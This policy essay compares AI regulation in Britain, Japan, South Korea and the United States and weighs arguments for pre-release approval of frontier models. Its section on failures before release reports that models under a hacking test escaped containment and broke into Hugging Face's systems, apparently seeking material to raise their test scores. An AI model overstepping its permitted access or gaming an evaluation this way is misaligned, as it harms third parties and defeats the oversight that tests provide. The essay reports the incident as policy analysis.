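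Governments can sometimes extend a law from another field to AI. In June, the United States briefly used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which was fast and required no new agency. But export controls restrict the use of a model abroad, so they do little about domestic misuse or accidents during testing, such as the one in which an OpenAI agent compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

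Whether III.2 supports a new rule here depends on what "adequately" means. An opponent could say that hacking is already a crime, so existing law covers the problem. A supporter could answer that criminal law mostly works after the damage, and that if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can take them back. The supporter has the better argument in this case, because punishing an attacker afterwards does not replace the missing power to prevent harm.

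A government that accepts this still has to choose who enforces the new rule. It could extend the powers of a cyber security agency, turn a testing institute into a regulator, or create a new body. Under III.3, governments should rely on existing legal frameworks "where possible", which slightly favours using an existing body. But the principles do not forbid any of the three options, even if the White House had hoped they would.

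### The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

Each of these three countries could say that its arrangements fit III.1 to III.3, although they differ a good deal.

| | AI-specific law | Who is in charge | Specialist institute | Penalties under the AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None for frontier AI | Existing regulators, each in its own sector | AI Security Institute, without regulatory powers | Not applicable |
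| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | A cabinet-level headquarters coordinates, and ministries keep their sector rules | AI Safety Institute, without regulatory powers | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | The science ministry, alongside sector regulators | AI Safety Institute, for research and testing | Fines of up to 30 million won, with a grace period of at least a year |

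The British approach dates from a March 2023 white paper, in which the Conservative government proposed that existing regulators, rather than a new one, should handle AI. According to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, that government expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, while the Labour government that followed put more weight on promoting innovation. Labour has not yet introduced the binding rules promised in its manifesto. RPC's *UK AI regulation* reports that a private member's bill to create an AI Authority stalled after its first reading in the House of Lords in March 2025.

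The government's programme for the current session, announced in May 2026, contained no plans for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. It did include a bill to give regulatory sandboxes a firmer legal basis. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, described the government as "threading AI through sector-specific reform".

Pressure for a law has grown since then. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that in September the government declined to support a bill banning superintelligent AI but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Narayan told Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier model there. Breese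 quotes a technology lawyer who said Narayan was overstating the law. Narayan's argument also doesn't address models that companies train abroad and offer to British users. Two weeks later he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

The House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and halt a release. The committee stressed that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it sees new models before release. According to Burges Salmon, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has also warned that the government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Most of the ten gaps are missing powers or duties,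 which Parliament could give to AISI, an existing regulator or a new agency.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. Such a committee coordinates ministers and has no powers over companies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also mentions a further £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. A separate cyber security bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but he is seeking this through an international agreement and has so far only asked companies to be open. As of early December, Britain has considerable expertise in frontier AI but few legal powers to regulate it.

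Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister and made up of all cabinet ministers. Under the act, companies should cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies guidance. Ministries and sector regulators continue to apply their own laws, so the medical authorities would deal with the dosing tool. For the hacking model, Japan would depend mostly on persuasion and its general criminal law. Persuasion works better with domestic companies, which have reason to stay on good terms with the ministries, than with a foreign developer.

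South Korea has gone furthest towards horizontal regulation without setting up a separate AI regulator. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending have extra duties to manage risks, keep documents and arrange human oversight. A company that has already taken equivalent measures under another law counts as having complied, which is close to the ministers' aim of not duplicating existing protections. The maker of the dosing tool could therefore meet many of its duties through medical-device law.

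The hacking model could come under the Korean act because of the amount of computation used to train it, whatever sector its users work in. The act's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, and developers of systems that reach it must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to the ministry. However, the maximum fine is only about $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

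## The US case against an "FDA for AI"

David Sacks, Trump's outside adviser on AI, made the bluntest American argument in Chapel Hill in a video address to the ministers on 1 September. He argued against pre-approval, a requirement that an authority approve a product before anyone may sell or release it. Sacks previously led AI policy at the White House, and the press called him the "AI czar".

The Carolina Principles do not mention pre-approval, so a G20 member could require it for AI without contradicting the text. Opponents of such a requirement could still cite aim III.6, which covers the downsides of delay. The US government itself has a voluntary review of some advanced models before release.

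### What Sacks told the ministers

The fullest account of the speech is IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026). Sacks said an "FDA for AI" would be "a disaster for us". The name refers to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. He said new medicines and aircraft can take years to be approved, while AI companies release new models every two months, so an agency that had to approve each model would build up a long queue. He compared such an agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences.

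He expected newcomers to suffer most. Young founders started Meta and Google in modest settings, and Sacks doubted that they could have navigated a "bureaucratic maze" in Washington. He credited Silicon Valley's success to "permissionless innovation", entrepreneurs' freedom to launch a product without asking the government first. Under this approach, governments could regulate a product once it had succeeded and they understood its effects better.

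Sacks argued that AI is already subject to plenty of law, including laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy, copyright, faulty products and images made or shared without consent. He said governments could also consider more transparency requirements, disclosures and audits, and could use antitrust law if one or two companies came to dominate the market. Together, these measures would be a fair amount of regulation. An audit can be as thorough as an approval review, but the auditor cannot hold back the product until the audit is finished.

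IANS's account of the speech does not mention China, whose delegates were in the audience. In June, Sacks had put the American lead over China at "six to nine months" and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. In August he argued with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", that is, of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

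### How medicines and aircraft win approval

A drug company first tests a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals. Before it gives the medicine to people, it must send its plans to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. Trials on people follow, usually in three phases over several years. The company applies for permission to sell the medicine only after these trials.

The FDA takes 60 days to check that an application is complete and can refuse to review it if it is not. Its reviewers then examine the trial data, and may inspect the factory and consult outside experts. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets the target times for drugs with new active ingredients. The agency aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications within ten months of the end of the 60-day check, and 90 percent of priority applications within six.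 That is about twelve months and eight months from the day the application arrives. A major addition to the application can extend the target by three months.

The FDA mostly keeps to this timetable. Its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* gives a preliminary on-time rate of 100 percent for new active ingredients that year. The agency can meet its deadline without approving the drug, however. Of the applications filed the year before, it approved 76 percent of those with priority status and 68 percent of standard ones in the first round. A company whose application is not approved can correct the problems and apply again, which adds roughly two to six months of review.

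Sacks was therefore right that a medicine takes years to reach approval, but most of that time goes on trials rather than agency review. How long approval would take for AI depends on what a developer would have to prove. It could take years if the developer had to run long trials with real users, but might take only months or even weeks if the agency just examined tests the developer had already run.

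The FDA has tried to review products much faster. Its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, announced in June 2025, aims to decide on selected products within one to two months, under the same safety standards. The agency had listed nine approvals by mid-July 2026. But the American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* raises concerns about a "largely discretionary" pathway. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* quotes a critic who wrote that the agency's political leaders had made nearly all the approval decisions. The program also covers only a few favoured products, so it is weak evidence that an agency could review every product that fast.

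Aircraft certification is spread over more of a product's life. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, then the manufacturer's production system, and requires a certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft. Early in the design work, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on how the company will show that the aircraft meets each requirement. Certification often takes five years or more for a new airliner and usually less for a modified version of an approved design.

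The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. That saves time, but congressional investigators faulted the arrangement after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Once a type of aircraft is in service, the FAA can order repairs to all of them or ground them.

### How long the queue would be

Suppose a developer submits a new model every two months and each review takes ten months. By the time the agency finishes with the first model, the developer has submitted four more, and from then on five are always under review. The average number under review is the length of a review divided by the time between submissions:

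| Length of review | Comparable FDA target | Models under review per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Standard review, counted from arrival | 6 |
| 10 months | Standard review, after the 60-day check | 5 |
| 8 months | Priority review, counted from arrival | 4 |
| 2 months | Slow end of the fast lane | 1 |
| 1 month | Fast end of the fast lane | 0.5 |

Half a model means the agency has one of the developer's models under review half the time and none the rest of the time.

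Sacks's worry is justified if AI reviews take as long as the FDA's. A developer whose model came out ten months late would be selling something that four of its own newer models had already overtaken, and it might decide that some of those were not worth finishing. Sacks estimates the American lead over China at six to nine months, so a ten-month wait would be longer than the entire lead, while a one-month wait would be between a ninth and a sixth of it.

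But the calculation assumes that the agency has enough staff to review five models at once. In that case the queue stays at five and the public still gets a new model every two months, but each arrives ten months later. If the agency had only one team per developer, reviewing one model at a time, the queue would keep growing. After 20 months the developer would have submitted ten models and the team would have finished two. If reviews took one month, the same team would be idle half the time and could take on a second developer.

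The calculation also assumes that every release needs a review. Many new models are smaller or cheaper versions of earlier ones. If only one release in three needed approval, a developer would submit one every six months, and even ten-month reviews would leave fewer than two awaiting approval on average. Developers might also combine improvements into fewer, larger releases.

Delaying a release would not have to delay research either, since a developer could keep training its next model, and using it in-house, while it waited for approval. If the law covered every company releasing a model in the United States, Chinese companies would need the same approval. They could still sell to the rest of the world in the meantime. Whether American developers could do the same would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

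None of this arithmetic measures how much harm the reviews would prevent, and a month's delay is too long if a review finds nothing.

### The argument for approval first

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting of frontier models. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants mandatory testing by a qualified third party, modelled on aviation, and would let the government block or reverse a release. Amodei sells frontier models and might gain from rules that burden rivals, but his proposal is narrower than the one Sacks attacks. It would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the government could block them only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of an AI system, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

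Both are mainly concerned with irreversible harm. Sacks would let a product succeed before regulating it, which works when the early accidents are small but works badly if the first serious accident is a released pathogen. Sexton concedes that such catastrophes are still theoretical, but argues that the capabilities behind them, especially in hacking, already exist.

Amodei accepts much of the reasoning for waiting. He writes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that lawmakers in 2023 and 2024 would probably have written rules against the wrong dangers. For that reason, Anthropic supported transparency laws first. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Sacks and Amodei both think governments should learn about a risk before they regulate it, but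 Amodei thinks they have now learned enough about these four risks.

Supporters of pre-approval can also point out that outsiders see only the test results and near misses that a developer chooses to publish. In September, New York Times reporters revealed that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible, according to the article as quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Pre-approval would give developers a strong reason to hand over such evidence, because they could not sell a model until they did. But a law on disclosure and audits could bring out the same facts, and Sacks said he was open to both. Secrecy alone is therefore a better argument for compulsory audits than for pre-approval.

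The remaining argument is that lawsuits are too weak a deterrent. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that safety rules work better than lawsuits when whoever causes the harm could not pay for all of it or might never be sued. Both conditions can apply to AI. Few victims of a cyberattack could prove which model the attacker had used, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Kahn reports that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, which suggests that the largest developers could pay for most lesser disasters, though a small company that publishes a powerful model could not.

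Shavell's analysis also supports Sacks's position. If companies know far more than the regulator about the risks of their products, the threat of a lawsuit may work better than rules, because it gives them a reason to use what they know. Marcus expects high punitive damages if anyone sues OpenAI for harm caused by its agents, since the ignored warnings would be evidence against it. The case for pre-approval is strongest where the possible harm is too large for any company to pay for, which is true of roughly the four risks Amodei lists but not of most uses of AI.

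Supporters of an "FDA for AI" also acknowledge its drawbacks. Sexton writes that agencies like the FDA can take years to act and that a president could use control over model releases for reasons other than safety. He wants decisions to block a model to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Private auditors might be faster, but he warns that they could approve models without real scrutiny because the companies they audit would pay them.

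Another problem is who would do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a rival proposal from OpenAI, under which an evaluator would assess models but could not block them. It concludes that most of what the scheme needs, including defined thresholds and institutions to assess models, does not exist yet. This gap is at least as serious for Amodei's proposal, because a mistaken test does more damage when it can stop a release.

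### Do the comparisons hold?

The DMV is an odd comparison, since it licenses drivers and registers cars but does not approve new car designs. Sexton, on the other side of the debate, makes a similar mistake when he lists cars among the products that the United States vets before they reach the public. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator can test the cars afterwards and order a recall. Cars therefore support Sacks's case better than Sexton's, although the federal standards are binding and far more detailed than anything that exists for AI.

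Sacks's point about founders is a good objection to a law that covers every AI product, but a much weaker one to a law that applies only above a computation threshold. Two students with an idea for a search engine or a social network would fall far below the threshold and would build on someone else's approved model. The rule would affect a start-up that wanted to train a frontier model, but a start-up that can afford that much computation can probably afford lawyers too. Amodei says many of the rules that Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies or less capable models.

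Medicines are a poor match for AI in some ways. A drug's molecule stays the same, and the FDA approves it for stated conditions after trials measure whether it helps patients who have them. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and nobody has an agreed test for whether it is safe. Aircraft are a closer match because engineers keep modifying them, as developers do with AI models, and the FAA continues to monitor them in service. But the FAA bases its standards on decades of crash investigations. An AI agency would start with very little comparable evidence, so its early approvals would deserve less trust than an airliner's certificate.

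An AI model can also be easier to withdraw than a drug. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for everyone within hours, whereas pills already sold are in people's homes. A developer cannot switch off a model whose weights it has published, so the case for checks before release is much stronger for open models than for closed ones, unless a few hours of access would be enough to do the damage.

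Kahn responds to Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which shows that regulation does not have to end competition. The example fits Sacks's argument better than Kahn seems to realize, because health departments inspect kitchens but do not approve each new dish. It also suggests that regulators could supervise AI without making each model wait for approval, by inspecting developers regularly and letting them release models between inspections. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes a proposal of this kind, to assess the most capable models within each company about once a quarter.

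### Failures before release

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for material that would help them score higher on the test. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the immediate damage was limited, but a similar breach at a hospital or power grid could have been far worse.

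Requiring approval at release would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI had not asked to release that model, so an agency that examined only finished products would not have reviewed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved.

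A release rule could add to this kind of risk. To show that a model cannot carry out a dangerous cyberattack, testers have to let it try, and OpenAI was running such a test. If approval required more of these tests, and delay cost the company money, staff would be under pressure to run them quickly. The rule would therefore have to cover how companies contain and monitor the tests, as well as the results.

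Existing law did not do much better. Booth reports that no law governs the security of models a company uses internally, and that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident. State laws in California and New York require reports only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, but only after the break-in. Like a simple release rule, the existing laws Sacks lists do not let anyone outside the company step in while a test is going wrong.

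OpenAI staff saw in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and after another alert on 27 June they decided that the evaluation could continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. An outside inspector with access to those alerts and the power to pause the test might have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but might also have misjudged the alerts as the staff did.

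The FDA and the FAA both have powers of this kind. A drug company needs the FDA's consent before it tests a new medicine on people, and a manufacturer needs the FAA's permission before it flies a prototype. An "FDA for AI" that copied only the final approval decision would omit the power most relevant to the Hugging Face incident. Sexton's proposal partly includes it, because he wants safety evaluations throughout development. Amodei's would require prompt reports of serious incidents and strong security around model weights, but protecting weights from theft does not necessarily keep a model from breaking out.

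OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the incident, Kahn reports. In November it said it now monitors all internal uses in which models have access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Sacks would leave such decisions to the companies. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". OpenAI had good commercial reasons to improve after such a public failure, but a competitor that has not had one may be slower to spend money on similar measures.

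## How the United States oversees advanced AI at home

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model. Federal officials still examine some of the most capable models before release, under rules they have not published. In June, they barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Axios' *EU tech chief* quotes Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, as saying she did not see the transatlantic difference as "so like black and white". She said American safeguards often come through court cases but address very similar concerns.

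### The 30-day review

The Commerce Department was arranging tests before any formal review existed. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month Trump walked away from a draft executive order with a 90-day review period, as told in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3 sets out the process:

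1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early.

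The 30 days of access run up to the model's release to partners, though press reports usually say only that access comes 30 days before release. The public may therefore get the model later still. Even so, a month is about as fast as the FDA's quickest drug reviews and would cause little of the queue that Sacks warned about.

Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence or "preclearance" requirement. The order also gives officials no power to stop or delay the release of a model that concerns them. The test covers only hacking, so the review would not include a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

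The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the detailed framework on time, but would not reveal its contents. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. An official said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Three people told Axios that only participating companies would see the details, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no public version seems to have appeared since.

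Keeping the test itself secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the exact tasks could train a model to hide its abilities, and an attacker could learn what to try. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules on confidentiality or on choosing partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up that cannot read the rules is at a disadvantage against a company that helped write them.

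Altman confirmed during the Chapel Hill meeting that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. He told Axios that the process was voluntary but that "we of course did it." "Of course" could mean that OpenAI thought the review was sensible or that it saw no real alternative. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be nearly mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Another law firm's analysis, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications".

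By mid-July, before the framework was complete, OpenAI had made major changes to its Sol model at the request of government officials, according to 杨's *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI and Anthropic both thought the government's interventions were heavier than the actual risk warranted.

### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

In April, Anthropic judged its strongest model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of cyber defenders, the Berkeley law professor Gadinis writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). In June, Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. By 18 June, the government had sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

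The Commerce Department runs most export controls, and it can notify a single company by letter that a particular product needs a licence, without first writing a general rule. Officials probably used that power to control Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Bloomberg's report in The Star does not name the legal provision. The controls applied even to close allies in Europe. 杨 writes that the models went completely offline for a time, perhaps because Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

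Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It is unclear exactly when the controls ended. Bloomberg called them brief and reported in early September that no lasting restriction remained. Gadinis writes that Anthropic widened access to its most capable model in July, after the federal government approved the move. If that approval lifted the controls, they lasted a few weeks.

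The episode shows how much the government can do without a new law or agency. But the government published no criteria, so other developers could not tell which abilities would trigger the next letter. In Chapel Hill, Kratsios credited American success partly to regulatory clarity, Curi reports. Six weeks earlier, Silicon Valley leaders had been complaining that the government's restrictions on new models lacked consistency and transparency.

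### Commerce, OSTP and the agencies around them

Lutnick's Commerce Department and Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) jointly hosted the G20 ministers while competing for influence over AI policy at home. Commerce has the stronger legal powers. It controls export licensing and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. OSTP mainly advises the president, and one of Curi's sources described its staff as "thinkers".

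Some of the friction in Chapel Hill was petty. One source blamed poor coordination for Musk appearing by video, while another said Musk's team had always wanted a video appearance. Kratsios also raised data centres with Musk, although officials had planned to avoid the subject before the midterm elections. Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team," and a White House spokesperson dismissed the account of a split as "fake news".

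In his June order, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber security agency to design the review in consultation with Kratsios and Commerce. The NSA director must also consult Kratsios, but need not consult Commerce, before deciding which models count. The NSA's involvement makes sense because it knows more about hacking than any other agency, but as an intelligence agency it is used to keeping its findings secret.

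CAISI's independence has also suffered. In June officials told it to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Gadinis notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a way around the model's safeguards and published the result. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

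### Three proposals for stronger oversight

The administration's own proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, which writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). 杨 reports that Bessent helped draft a plan for a similar AI body, which the industry would fund and the SEC would oversee. Technology and financial companies would help set the safety standards.

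Hassabis published a similar plan in July, in which independent experts would examine models using money and computing power from the industry. Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, praised it. Such a body could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and could rewrite its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. But the companies paying for it might also control it. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, based on the record of financial regulation, that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

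Congress also made FINRA membership a legal duty for most brokers, which a president cannot do by executive order. Without a similar law, an AI body would depend on companies volunteering, or on whatever pressure the government could apply through contracts and export licences.

In the Senate, the Republican majority leader, John Thune, has been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to regulate frontier developers. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that it would require them to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. Gadinis describes the result as an office with the power to block a model's release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Thune still calls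 for a "light touch", the language of the Carolina Principles, so he evidently considers it compatible with a power to stop a dangerous model.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, goes much further and wants to pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department is in place. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September, would also outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in the magazine Reason.

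| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Power to stop a model | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body | An industry-funded organisation under the SEC | Undecided | Draft executive order stalled in August, with no sign since that Trump has signed one |
| Thune's bill | A federal office | Yes | Thune hoped in September to reintroduce it soon, with no sign of a Senate vote since |
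| Sanders's bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes, through a ban and a pause | Introduced in September, not law |

The draft order in the first row was circulating inside the administration within weeks of the Chapel Hill meeting, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Sacks was telling other governments that they did not need a new AI regulator while some of his colleagues were trying to create one. The two bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

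### Trump's post and the companies' accord

On 14 September, Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Thune replied the same day that "Congress has a job to do". Nine days later, Thune said that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, according to *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026).

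On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each board review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

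Several companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which is some evidence that a company can restrain itself. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the reporters he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents.

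Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The group, which includes Sacks, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's responsibility, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a study of risks to cyber security, biosecurity and control of the models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counting from 15 October, the report is due in mid-February.

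The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the task force met the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, gives the dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping its models from entering other systems in unexpected ways.
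- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by the same date.

The controls respond directly to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. But the companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and without a standard, an auditor can do little more than confirm that a company follows its own procedures. The White House's statement, as Reuters reports it, includes no penalty for missing a deadline.

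### Would an AI agency answer to the president?

Gadinis reads Trump's post as a warning about what a federal AI regulator would become. He writes that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal over policy disagreements. Without that protection, the official who decides whether to block a model could be fired for a decision the White House dislikes. Gadinis applies this argument to all three proposals, including the FINRA-style body, which he says would report to a Treasury official.

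A president could misuse such an agency by approving a friendly company's model or delaying a critic's. The FTC was one of the agencies whose leaders were protected from removal, and its chairman now helps run a White House task force. The pressure on CAISI suggests that testing bodies are also vulnerable to political influence.

Dismissal is only one check on an agency, though. Congress can also write precise criteria into law, require the agency to publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court. These limits would still bind a president who fired the agency's head. Some voters may also prefer someone they elected to make decisions this large. The argument is strongest against a law that leaves the decision to an official's discretion, and blocking a model for an uncertain risk would require a lot of it.

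Gadinis proposes modeling AI oversight on accounting instead. The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it for a quarter of a century. In 2001, a reform made under pressure from the SEC separated the board from the industry that funded it, and its members became full-time and left their firms. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments, but it has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. For AI, a similar board would write safety requirements, and auditors would check whether each developer meets them.

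That would fill the gap in the September accord, but the government would still have a role. Companies follow the accounting board's rules because public authorities require them to, and the club reformed only because the SEC would not otherwise recognise its work. A president hostile to the AI standards could decline to enforce them. Accountants also had centuries of practice to write down, whereas AI developers still disagree about how to show that a model is safe.

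### California's law

States have gone further than Washington in imposing legal duties on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same computation threshold as in South Korea. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

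California cannot use the act to block a model or order changes to it. The fine is small for companies of this size, and the definition of a serious incident is too narrow to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But a developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it can end up in court, which is a stronger sanction than any in the federal accord. The act also has an effect outside California, because anyone can read a published framework. In September the state registered outside inspectors, though Gadinis objects that they still lack a common written standard to inspect against.

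Congress may override state AI laws. A House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate negotiators' draft would also override them. Companies reasonably object to following 50 sets of rules, and a strong federal duty could protect people better than California's reporting law does. Without such a duty, an override would leave frontier developers bound mainly by general law and their own promises.

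### Does American practice contradict the message?

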